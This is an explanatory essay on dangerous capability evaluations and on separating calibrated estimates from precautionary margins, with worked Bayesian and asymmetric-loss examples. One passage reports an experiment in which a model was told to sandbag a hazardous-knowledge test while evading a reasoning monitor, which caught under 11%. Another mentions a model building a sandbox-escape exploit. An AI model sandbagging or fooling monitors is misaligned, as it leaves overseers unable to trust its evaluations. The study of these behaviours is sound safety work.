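# Calibrated estimates and precautionary margins in dangerous capability evaluations

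## What dangerous capability evaluations measure and what is decided from them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, things that could cause severe harm. Companies that build the most capable models run these tests mostly on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. They usually test a model before releasing it, and the results influence how tightly they secure it and who gets access.

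The decisions depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer's policy, or a rule, requires stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve company policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the independent evaluation organisation METR, contain such thresholds. Most thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology when it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create a known biological or chemical threat. Somebody has to judge whether a set of test scores meets that description. Evaluation practice also varies between developers. In a comparison of eight developers from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of cybersecurity evaluations for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

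### One evaluation from start to finish

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this release describes a biological weapons evaluation from start to finish.

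An evaluation begins with a threat scenario that specifies the attacker and the attacker's goal. In the scenario Anthropic labels CB-1, someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, gets significant help from the model in making and using a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons and a well-resourced team, and the worry is that the model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

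Nobody can test CB-1 directly, because the direct test would be an attempt to build the weapon. Evaluators look instead for contained tasks that draw on the same skills. Anthropic ran these automated ones:

| Task | What the model has to do | Anthropic's mark for notable capability | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Plan the acquisition of a pathogen from end to end | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
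| Long-form virology, task 2 | The same, for a second process | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answer multiple-choice questions about virology, with images | 0.221, the average of human experts | 0.58 |
| DNA synthesis screening evasion | Design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and slip past the checks of DNA suppliers | All five criteria for all ten pathogens | All five criteria for one of ten |

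A score means little unless readers know how much effort evaluators put into elicitation, which is getting a model to show its full ability. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than ignorance. For the CB-1 tasks, Anthropic took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version that had not been trained to refuse, though even that version occasionally declined or underperformed.

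OpenAI handled the problem differently in the biology tests for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It tested the ordinary model and counted every refusal as a correct answer. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, this raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 63% to 90%. The threshold was 80%, so whether the model exceeded it depended on how refusals were counted. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, excludes refused questions, which would give a score of about 86% on the same answers. OpenAI describes its adjusted score as a conservative upper bound, but it is one only with respect to refusals. OpenAI also warns that its evaluations are a lower bound on ability, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might draw out more.

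A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a test of hazardous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers. The experiment tested what Astra can do when instructed to sandbag, so it is not evidence that Astra sandbagged the real tests.

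The 0.221 in the table is the mean accuracy of 36 virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI uses the same questions but sets its bar at 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of those experts. Current models easily exceed both scores. The choice of bar could matter more on another OpenAI test, which involves finding errors in published laboratory protocols. Astra scored 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as correct, against an 80th-percentile score of 54% among 19 PhD scientists, and a bar at the scientists' average would have been lower.

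The hardest step is inferring from test scores how much a model would help a real attacker. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two studies with different results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If one in ten would have succeeded without the model, about one in three would succeed with it.) In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, researchers found no significant effect of AI on completing the several stages of the work. That trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind, and a trial of that size can miss a modest effect. Still, carrying out a protocol is different from writing one, and most automated tests are closer to measuring the ability to write one.

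Anthropic tried to narrow this gap with expert red teaming, in which specialists work with the model on a catastrophic scenario and rate how much it helped. The biologists' median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The testers also encountered order-of-magnitude errors and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these mistakes, while others carried them forward. Because the attacker in CB-1 is a relative novice, this finding is some evidence against real-world danger, even where the scores are high.

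### The verdict and its wording

Anthropic worded its CB-1 verdict in several ways. In the executive summary it wrote that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", but added that it held its judgement on chemical and biological risks with some uncertainty. In the summary of findings it wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, and that Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as having the capability. After the automated tests, it wrote that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. A reader could take the first wording to mean a probability well above one half, but the other two are compatible with almost any probability.

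Anthropic's safeguards, by contrast, are definite: classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, controls on who can get an exemption, a bounty for people who find ways around the protections, and security against theft of the model. With these in place, Anthropic considers the catastrophic risk in this category low "but still not negligible".

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch. It nevertheless kept the expanded restrictions on sensitive biology research that it had chosen for the previous model.

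### Ruling in and ruling out

Evaluators "rule in" a capability when they have good evidence that the model has it, and "rule it out" when they have good evidence that it does not. Ruling a capability in requires a different kind of test from ruling it out.

Ruling a capability in is easier when evaluators have seen the model use it, as OpenAI did when it assessed Astra's cyber capabilities. The company's "Critical" threshold covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model discovered such flaws in a hardened browser and built a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also chained several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account. These cases showed the core ability, though they did not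 directly establish that it extends to "many" systems. OpenAI declared the threshold met, having delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections.

Evaluators usually rule out a dangerous capability by testing the model on a task that is easier than the real thing but necessary for it. If the model fails after serious elicitation, it probably lacks the full capability. Passing is much weaker evidence that the model has it, because the model may still fail at the remaining steps. For this reason, Anthropic describes two of its CB-2 tests, on designing genetic sequences and predicting the behaviour of viral shells, as "necessary but insufficient" indicators.

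That leaves a wide middle, where the evidence settles nothing and the evaluator writes "we could not rule it out". The phrase describes the evidence. It is not a probability, and a small invented example makes the difference visible. An evaluator starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The test is an easy stand-in, which a model with the capability passes 95% of the time and a model without it passes 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence:

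- after a fail, the probability is (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.40), or about 1.4%;
- after a pass, it is (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60), or about 15%.

If the model fails the test, the evaluator might reasonably say the capability is ruled out. If it passes, she can truthfully say that she cannot rule the capability out, even though she still thinks it 85% likely that the model lacks it. An evaluator who put that probability at 90%, or who had run no test at all, could say the same. An easy or careless evaluation therefore leads to "cannot rule out" more often than a demanding one.

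A policy can attach consequences to an inconclusive evaluation. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its rules required stronger protections if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the higher standard, known as ASL-3, but applied it because the company "could not rule out the need". In a February entry on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research "is becoming increasingly difficult" and requires assessments that are more subjective than it would like.

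### Who reads the verdict

The first readers of evaluation results are the people who make decisions based on them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on the company's periodic risk reports and on any plans for deployment that follow. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, receive the decision and the report behind it. The company must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. "Could not rule it out" is little help in judging that, because the decision-makers need to know how likely the harm is and how large. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that general risk management already separates the analysts' work of estimating likelihood and consequences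 from the decision about whether the risk is acceptable, which comes later.

Outside reviewers need the details behind a verdict to check its reasoning. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, independent researchers agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2. They objected that the finding relied on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. They also estimated that the human participants in one sequence-design task had two to ten times the model's resources, which could have lowered the model's score. They found no sign that a third party had assessed the biological and chemical risk before release.

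To hold a company to a risk threshold, regulators must know whether its model is above or below it. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act asks companies to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds; METR quotes both. If a company says only that a model is being "treated as" above or below a threshold, regulators can't tell whether it actually is.

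An evaluation's verdict affects how customers can use the model. OpenAI told users that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, and it initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group. A security team or biology laboratory affected by such a restriction needs to know what evidence supports it and what finding would lead the developer to relax it.

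Other researchers use the scores to track progress from model to model, so they need to know how each one was produced. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, the order of two older models reversed. Claude Opus 5 had scored 0.59 to Claude Mythos 5's 0.56, but on the updated version it scored 0.55 to Mythos 5's 0.59. Anthropic reported both sets of scores and considered the differences unimportant. OpenAI's refusal adjustment, which counts each refusal as a success, could mislead more seriously. Astra refused more questions than its predecessors on some tests, so some of its reported scores jumped. OpenAI attributes most of that jump to safety training rather than greater ability. Anyone who plotted the adjusted scores without that explanation would mistake what was mainly a rise in refusals for a large gain in dangerous knowledge.

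These readers want different things from one verdict, and the evaluator who writes it has her own incentives. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. She knows that missing a danger could do far more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard, and that she would be blamed more for the miss. To be safe, she writes 30%. If her company strengthens its safeguards at anything above 5%, the decision is the same, because 10% was already enough. If the company acts only above 20%, she has triggered safeguards that her actual estimate would not have, and the executives believe they made the choice. In either case, everyone who later reads the 30% will think it was her reading of the evidence.

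## Estimates, corrections and margins

The evaluator who wrote 30% had folded her caution into her estimate. Keeping the two apart requires three definitions:

- A *calibrated estimate* is a stated probability or distribution that matches how often things turn out that way over many cases. (A distribution is a list of possible values with a probability for each.) When a calibrated evaluator says 10% on a hundred occasions, the thing happens on about ten of them.
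- A *bias correction* is an adjustment for a known error in measurement, such as weak elicitation. It belongs inside the estimate.
- A *precautionary margin* is extra caution that someone adds because missing a danger costs more than a false alarm. It belongs to the decision.

*Padding* is a precautionary margin that an evaluator mixes into a reported estimate without declaring it, such as the step from 10% to 30%.

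### A worked example

Suppose a model solves 40% of the tasks in a hacking test. With earlier models, evaluators found that better elicitation, such as more attempts or better tools, added 10 percentage points on average, so they estimate this model's real success rate at 50%. The executive in charge of safeguards is afraid of underestimating the model, so he plans for 60%.

The 10 points that the evaluators added are a bias correction, and the 10 that the executive added are a precautionary margin. They are the same size but would change for different reasons. If new experiments showed that better elicitation adds only 4 points, the estimate would fall to 44%, however much anyone feared an attack. If safeguards became much cheaper, the executive might plan for 70% without any new evidence about the model. Across many models assessed this way, the corrected figures should be right on average,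 while the planning figures should average 10 points too high.

If the evaluators had reported 60% as their estimate, 10 points of it would have been padding. The executive might have made the same decision, but without knowing that the evidence supported 50%.

Measurement scientists already keep the two adjustments separate. NIST, the US standards institute, assumes in its guidelines that a laboratory corrects for every recognised systematic error that matters. The correction can be positive, negative or zero. In AI testing, a negative correction would be right if the model had seen some of the test questions during training, because that inflates its score.

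Caution applies when somebody has to accept or reject an item. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2012) describe how to choose acceptance limits that balance the risk of passing a faulty item against the risk of rejecting a sound one. For instance, a factory whose bolts must be no thicker than 10 mm might accept only those that measure 9.9 mm or less. It would reject a bolt that measures 9.95 mm, but the inspector would still record its thickness as 9.95 mm.

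### Which number is "the estimate"?

Even an evaluator who adds no margin has several numbers to choose from. Suppose she is estimating how much a model would multiply an attacker's chance of success. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the multiplier is 1.2, a 30% chance that it is 2 and a 10% chance that it is 5.

The median, or middle value, is 1.2, because the multiplier has a 60% chance of being 1.2. The mean is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.82. The 95th percentile, which the true multiplier has at most a 5% chance of exceeding, is 5.

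These numbers all describe the same beliefs, but they imply very different levels of danger. If an attacker without the model would succeed once in 1,000 attempts, the model adds 0.2 successes per 1,000 at the median, 0.82 at the mean and 4 at the 95th percentile. The choice of percentile also matters, since the 90th is only 2.

Someone who wants the expected number of successful attacks needs the mean, which weights the unlikely fivefold increase by its probability. The median would still be 1.2 even if the worst case were a fiftyfold increase. An upper percentile suits someone designing safeguards to hold in nearly all cases.

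The statistician Tilmann Gneiting argued that anyone who asks for a single number has to tell the forecaster which one. As Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, explained, there are two ways to do this. One can name the quantity, such as the mean, or disclose in advance the scoring function, which is the formula for grading the forecast. A forecaster graded on squared error does best by reporting the mean. One graded on absolute error, the plain size of the miss, does best by reporting the median. The evaluator's beliefs about the multiplier give these expected errors:

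| Number reported | What it is | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Median | 0.62 | 1.64 |
| 1.82 | Mean | 0.74 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 95th percentile | 3.18 | 11.36 |

The 95th percentile does badly on both measures. It would be the best number to report only if underestimates cost far more than overestimates.

Gneiting ran a simulation to show what happens when nobody specifies the target of a forecast. Three imaginary forecasters made 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset whose value averaged about 1. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and forecast the true mean each day. The "pessimist" always forecast 0.05, and the "optimist" always forecast 5. The statistician won on squared error, but the pessimist narrowly beat her on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97. The optimist won on relative error, which divides the absolute error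 by the forecast. When the statistician tailored her forecast to each error measure, neither of the others beat her on any of them.

The US Census Bureau planned to grade its population estimates on several measures at once, including squared error and percentage error. Gneiting called minimising both an impossible task, because the best estimate for one is not the best for the other. Percentage error, which is popular in business, favours forecasts far below the mean or median.

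People who ask for an estimate often don't say which statistic they want. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observed that forecasters asked for their "best prediction" may report means, medians or other percentiles. A reader who sees "estimated multiplier: 5" therefore can't tell whether the evaluator padded her estimate or honestly reported a 95th percentile without labelling it.

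Gneiting thinks forecasters should ideally give the whole distribution. The evaluator could do that here in one line, letting each reader work out the number they need. This would also help with the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases, which safety teams might well want. Gneiting proved that no scoring function always makes an honest report of that average alone the best answer.

### Calibration and the "wet bias"

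Whichever number the evaluator reports, the distribution behind it should be calibrated. Weather forecasters, for example, can check their calibration because they state probabilities every day and soon find out whether it rained.

A 20% chance of rain means it will rain on 20% of days with exactly the same atmospheric conditions, as the psychologist Susan Joslyn explained in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009). Only about half the population understands this. Many people think it means rain will fall over 20% of the area, or for 20% of the time.

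A single forecast of a 20% chance of rain can't be checked, since it allows for both rain and dry weather. Researchers instead collect all the days with a 20% forecast and count how many were wet, then do the same for 30% and the other forecast values. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, did this with about 169,000 forecasts from the US television network's website, covering 42 places over 14 months. The network gave a same-day rain chance of 20% on 4,930 occasions. It rained on about 270 of them (5.5%), whereas if the forecasts had been calibrated, it would have rained on about 986.

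Chance alone will produce some mismatch. To allow for it, Bickel and Kim calculated a band that should contain the observed frequency 99% of the time if the forecasts are calibrated. For a stated probability f and N forecasts, the band is

f ± 2.576 × √(f(1 − f)/N).

If the network's 4,930 forecasts of a 20% chance of rain had been well calibrated, it should have rained between 18.5% and 21.5% of the time. The observed 5.5% is far outside that range. But the network's same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. Its errors were mostly in overstating small chances of rain.

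Meteorologists call a tendency to forecast too much rain a "wet bias", and a popular explanation is that forecasters do it on purpose. The statistician Nate Silver gave this explanation in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, in a passage that a reader posted in the comments at Econlib (2014). He wrote that people resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine, and that The Weather Channel deliberately exaggerated small chances of rain. Bruce Rose, a meteorologist at the company, told him that with unbiased forecasts "we'd probably be in trouble".

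Bickel and Kim, who also consulted Rose, suggested that the cause was instead the editing software. Forecasters changed a description such as "partly cloudy", and the software adjusted the underlying probabilities to fit. It appeared to treat all probabilities low enough for a "dry" forecast as nearly equivalent.

The excess was padding if Silver is right, but a measurement error in need of a bias correction if the software was responsible. Both causes may have contributed. Because the rain counts would look the same either way, miscalibration alone does not prove padding.

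Forecasters also err in the other direction. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) found a dry bias in forecasts for Oklahoma City from both of the media sources that gave numerical probabilities. When these sources put the chance of rain at 0%, it rained about 12% of the time.

The US National Weather Service, which Silver praised for its calibration, underestimated the chance of rain on average in a larger comparison. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) analysed nearly 13 million forecasts and found that the service's three-day forecasts for April to September averaged 15.8%, while the actual frequency was 21.9%. Part of the gap may exist because the service leaves very small probabilities off its website and the researchers counted a blank as zero.

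A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. It rained in about 18% of Bickel and Kim's same-day cases. A forecaster who said 18% every time would have been calibrated overall, but wouldn't have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

AI evaluators have far fewer cases to learn from than weather forecasters. With only 40 forecasts of 20%, Bickel and Kim's band would run from about 4% to 36%. A bias as large as The Weather Channel's would fall inside that band, so it would go unnoticed.

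### Harder cases

Philosophers dispute whether any estimate can be entirely free of caution. Still, the definitions work in several cases that look awkward at first.

The size of a correction can be uncertain. In the hacking example, better elicitation added 10 percentage points on average, but the gain may have varied a lot between models. Suppose 60% of earlier models gained 5 points, 20% gained 10 and 20% gained 25. The new model's real success rate then has a 60% chance of being 45%, a 20% chance of being 50% and a 20% chance of being 65%, so the estimate is a distribution whose mean is still 50%.

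NIST likewise treats a correction as having its own uncertainty, and includes that uncertainty in the measurement result. But uncertainty is no reason to apply the largest possible correction. An evaluator who added 25 points "because our elicitation might have been weak", and reported 65% as her mean estimate, would have padded that estimate by 15 points. An executive who saw the whole distribution could still plan for 65%, while knowing that the real rate was probably lower.

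An estimate that assumes a worst-case attacker, such as the well-resourced team in Anthropic's CB-2 scenario, can still be calibrated, because the assumption is part of the question. Suppose expert teams using a model would succeed in 40% of attempts and novices in 4%. If one attempt in ten comes from an expert team and the rest come from novices, the overall success rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 4% = 7.6%. The 40% figure is calibrated for expert teams, but evaluators who present it as the success rate of attackers in general have added a margin without changing the number. The decision to focus on expert teams may itself be precautionary, and it may be sensible. Readers can recognize that precaution if evaluators name the scenario.

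Testing a model with its refusals removed corrects a bias in estimates of what the model can do. But the harm the released model will cause depends partly on how often attackers get past the refusals. Unless they always do, a score from the unrestricted version will overstate the help they receive.

OpenAI raised GPT-6 Astra's laboratory score from 63% to 90% by counting every refused question as correct. Excluding those questions would have given 86%. The 23-point rise from 63% to 86% is a bias correction if the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the rest. The other 4 points are a precautionary margin, because they depend on the assumption that it would have answered every refused question correctly, which is cautious rather than likely. OpenAI disclosed the method, so the margin is not padding.

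### Two meanings of "conservative"

The word "conservative" can hide all these distinctions because people use it for errors in opposite directions. In May 2026, more than a hundred people from AI companies, universities, governments and civil society met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their document describes most AI risk evaluations as conservatively biased, meaning they underestimate the worst a model could do. Testers can report only the bad behaviour they find, and they may have missed something worse.

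Regulators of chemicals or radiation usually call a risk estimate conservative when it is more likely to be too high than too low. OpenAI followed this usage when it called its refusal-adjusted score a conservative upper bound. Anthropic applied the word to a decision rather than an estimate when it "conservatively treated" earlier models as having a dangerous capability.

The two uses of "conservative" lead to contradictory descriptions of the same test. The Singapore document lists testing models without refusals as a way to make evaluations less conservative, while a regulator would say it makes them more conservative. In the hacking example, one reader could call 40% conservative because it reflects only what the model has demonstrated, and another could call 60% conservative because it reduces the risk of missing a dangerous capability. Evaluators would be clearer if they wrote "probably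 too low" or "probably too high".

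## How unequal penalties change the number a forecaster reports

Even a careful, honest forecaster may pad her estimate. If errors in one direction are penalized more than errors in the other, she can lower her expected penalty by shifting her number in the direction with the smaller penalty. Between 1969 and 1997, economists worked out how far she should shift it.

A *loss function* assigns a penalty to each possible forecast error. Under *asymmetric loss*, an error in one direction carries a larger penalty than an equal error in the other. The *penalty ratio* is the penalty for underestimating by one unit divided by the penalty for overestimating by one unit.

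The economist Clive Granger observed in a 1969 article, *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (reprinted in his collected papers, Granger 2001), that forecasting theory usually assumed the penalty for an error grows with its square, whether the forecast is too high or too low. He thought this unrealistic for economics and management, where errors in one direction often cost more than equal errors in the other. As a practical remedy, he suggested adding a constant to the forecast.

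### Straight-line penalties

Suppose an evaluator has to report one number for a model's true success rate on a set of hacking tasks. Each percentage point of underestimation costs her a, and each point of overestimation costs her b. She can find her best report by asking whether to raise it by one small step:

- If the true rate is above her report, the step saves her a. The probability of this is 1 − F, where F is the probability that the true rate is at or below her report.
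- If the true rate is at or below her report, the step costs her b. The probability of this is F.

She should keep raising the number until the two sides balance, at a(1 − F) = bF. This gives

F = a/(a + b).

A forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the a/(a + b) quantile of her beliefs, where a is the penalty per unit of underestimation and b is the penalty per unit of overestimation. This is the median when the two penalties are equal, and the 90th percentile when a is nine times b.

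The rule works for any probability distribution. The evaluator in the earlier example assigned probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to attack multipliers of 1.2, 2 and 5. Her best report is 1.2 for penalty ratios below 1.5, 2 for ratios between 1.5 and 9, and 5 for ratios above 9.

When the beliefs follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best report is

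μ + σ × Φ⁻¹(a/(a + b)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile into a number of standard deviations above the mean. For the 90th percentile that number is 1.28. An evaluator with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points should report 56.4%. If her standard deviation is 15 points, she should report 69.2%, although her mean is the same.

The evaluator has a strong incentive to report a number other than her mean. At a ratio of 9 to 1, with b set to 1, the evaluator with the wider beliefs expects a penalty of about 60 if she reports her mean and about 26 if she reports 69.2%.

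Cain and Janssen (1995), in *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, calculated the best adjustment for a range of penalty ratios. They also did so for a loss function in which the cost on each side grows with the square of the error:

| Penalty ratio | Best percentile, straight-line penalties | Padding in standard deviations, straight-line penalties | Padding in standard deviations, squared penalties |
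|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 67th | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 80th | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 91st | 1.34 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 99th | 2.33 | 1.72 |

Under straight-line penalties, raising the penalty ratio from 10 to 100 increases the padding by about three quarters, while tripling the standard deviation triples the padding. The padding can therefore depend more on the quality of the evidence than on how unequal the penalties are.

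### Why a constant margin goes wrong

Granger's constant adjustment works when the forecaster is equally uncertain every time. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, extended the theory to cases where the uncertainty changes. They proved that when the forecaster's beliefs follow a normal distribution and the loss depends only on the size and direction of the error, the best adjustment depends on the loss function and the variance (the square of the standard deviation), but not on the mean.

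They also found that a constant adjustment can be worse than none. Suppose an evaluator's penalty per point is nine times as large for underestimates as for overestimates, and she always adds 12.8 points to her mean estimate, the right amount for a standard deviation of 10. If she tests one capability so thoroughly that her standard deviation is only 2, adding 12.8 points gives her an expected penalty of about 12.8. Reporting the mean would give 8.0, and adding 2.6 points, the best adjustment, would give 3.5.

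### Penalties that accelerate

Linear penalties treat a miss of 30 points as three times as bad as a miss of 10. That may be too mild for dangerous capabilities, since a small underestimate might change nothing while a large one leaves a dangerous model without safeguards. In the 1970s, the economist Hal Varian devised a loss function for property tax assessments that penalizes large errors in one direction much more heavily. It is called LINEX because the penalty rises almost linearly for errors in one direction and almost exponentially for errors in the other.

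Let e be the true value minus the report, so that e is positive for an underestimate. Leaving out a scaling constant that does not affect the result, the LINEX loss is

L(e) = exp(ae) − ae − 1.

The parameter a now sets how lopsided the penalty is. With a = 0.1, the penalty for an underestimate of 10 points is about twice the penalty for an overestimate of the same size. The ratio is almost 8 for errors of 30 points and about 36 for errors of 50 points.

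Deriving the best report takes three steps. Y denotes the unknown true value, r the report, and E an average over the forecaster's beliefs.

1. The expected loss is exp(−ar) × E[exp(aY)] − a(E[Y] − r) − 1.
2. At the minimum, the slope with respect to r is zero, so exp(ar) = E[exp(aY)].
3. For normal beliefs, E[exp(aY)] = exp(aμ + a²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by a gives r = μ + aσ²/2.

The forecaster reports her mean plus a padding of *a*/2 times the variance. Tripling the standard deviation therefore multiplies the padding by nine. If *a* = 0.1, she adds 1.25 points to a mean of 50% when the standard deviation is 5 points, and 11.25 points when it is 15.

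Under both loss functions, an evaluator pads an estimate most when she is least certain of it. Suppose she has tested a model's hacking ability thoroughly and puts it at 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. She has tested its biology skills only briefly and puts them at 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Under straight-line penalties of 9 to 1, she reports 66.4% for hacking and 69.2% for biology, which reverses the order of her estimates. Under LINEX with a = 0.1, she reports 61.25% for both.

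More testing can also make the model seem to have become weaker to someone who sees only her reports. If further biology tests leave her mean at 50% but cut the standard deviation to 5 points, her straight-line report falls from 69.2% to 56.4%.

The shape of the penalties affects the number a forecaster reports, even when people agree on the facts. Cain and Janssen interviewed a real estate agent about the losses from valuing a house too high or too low. The agent considered overestimates about 1.5 times as bad as equal underestimates. Cain and Janssen fitted three loss functions to the answers. For a typical prediction error of about $8,500, the linear function implies lowering a valuation by roughly $2,100, the squared function by $1,200 and LINEX by $800. Even a cooperative forecaster who had thought hard about her penalties could not determine the right adjustment very precisely.

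### Reporting a probability

Many evaluations are meant to answer a yes/no question, such as whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Let p be the probability the evaluator believes it has, and r the probability she reports. Under a squared-error penalty, her penalty is (1 − r)² if the model has crossed the threshold and r² if it has not. This is a *proper scoring rule*, a way of grading forecasts that gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they believe.

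Now suppose her managers multiply the penalty by w whenever the model turns out to have the capability, because they care more about misses. Her expected penalty becomes

wp(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

Setting the slope to zero gives wp(1 − r) = (1 − p)r, so her best report is

r = wp/(wp + 1 − p).

With w = 9, an evaluator who believes the probability is 10% reports 50%. The evaluator multiplies the odds by w, so odds of 1 to 9 become 9 to 9, or even.

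| True belief | Report at w = 3 | Report at w = 9 | Report at w = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 8.3% | 50% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 98.8% | 99.9% |

The evaluator who believed 10% and wrote 30% was acting as if w were about 3.9. She would add no padding if she were certain either way. At w = 9, the padding is largest when she believes 25%, which she would report as 75%.

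Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, proved that the formula holds beyond squared error for a broad class of proper scoring rules, including the logarithmic one that engineers often use to train AI models. They then tested it on software that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Engineers often weight missed cases more heavily when training such software, because the disease is rare and missing it is dangerous.

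The researchers used 112,120 X-rays and trained versions with w equal to 1, 9 and 99. Only the version with equal weights (w = 1) gave calibrated probabilities. The other two overstated the chance of pneumonia by close to the amounts that the formula predicts. Career concerns cannot affect software, so the experiment isolates the effect of the penalties. It does not establish that people's estimates would shift by the same amounts, since people are not given an explicit formula for blame.

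In the extreme case, people check a forecast only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir et al., 2015) describes this as common in public life and cites the earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. A court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter in a case about the failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court later acquitted the scientists but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

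If false alarms carry no penalty, w is effectively infinite and the best report is 100%, whatever the evidence. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that exaggerating is attractive because it does the forecaster no harm while nothing happens and brings great personal benefit if the disaster comes.

Lerch and colleagues simulated the effect with 10,000 cases. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all cases, the extremist's average error was about four times as large (2.51 against 0.64). But among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was smaller (1.16 against 1.35). This advantage is greatest when events are hard to predict. When the evidence is strong, the first forecaster has the smaller error even in the extreme cases.

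### Recovering the belief

A reader who knows w can undo the padding by dividing the reported odds by w. As a formula,

p = r/(r + w(1 − r)).

When Caplin and colleagues applied this correction to the pneumonia scores, the probabilities became calibrated again, so the padding had distorted the scores without removing the information the software had learned.

A reader who does not know w cannot work out the forecaster's belief from the report. A report of 50% could come from a belief of 50% with w = 1, 25% with w = 3, 10% with w = 9 or 1% with w = 99. Even a reader who is sure that w lies between 3 and 20 can only narrow the belief behind the 50% to between about 5% and 25%.

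For quantities such as a success rate, knowing the exact penalties is not enough to work out the forecaster's mean from the reported number. At a ratio of 9 to 1, a report of 69.2% could come from a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 points, or from a mean of 62.8% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The reader also needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was.

Rounding can make it impossible to recover the original belief from the report. With w = 99, beliefs of 70% and 95% lead to reports of 99.6% and 99.9%. An evaluator who rounds to the nearest whole per cent will write 100% for both.

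Heavy penalties may also weaken the reason to gather evidence. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of making image-recognition software cautious. They trained one version with a 99 to 1 weight on the class they cared about. They trained the other with equal weights and applied the 99 to 1 weight to its predictions afterwards. They judged both by the 99 to 1 standard.

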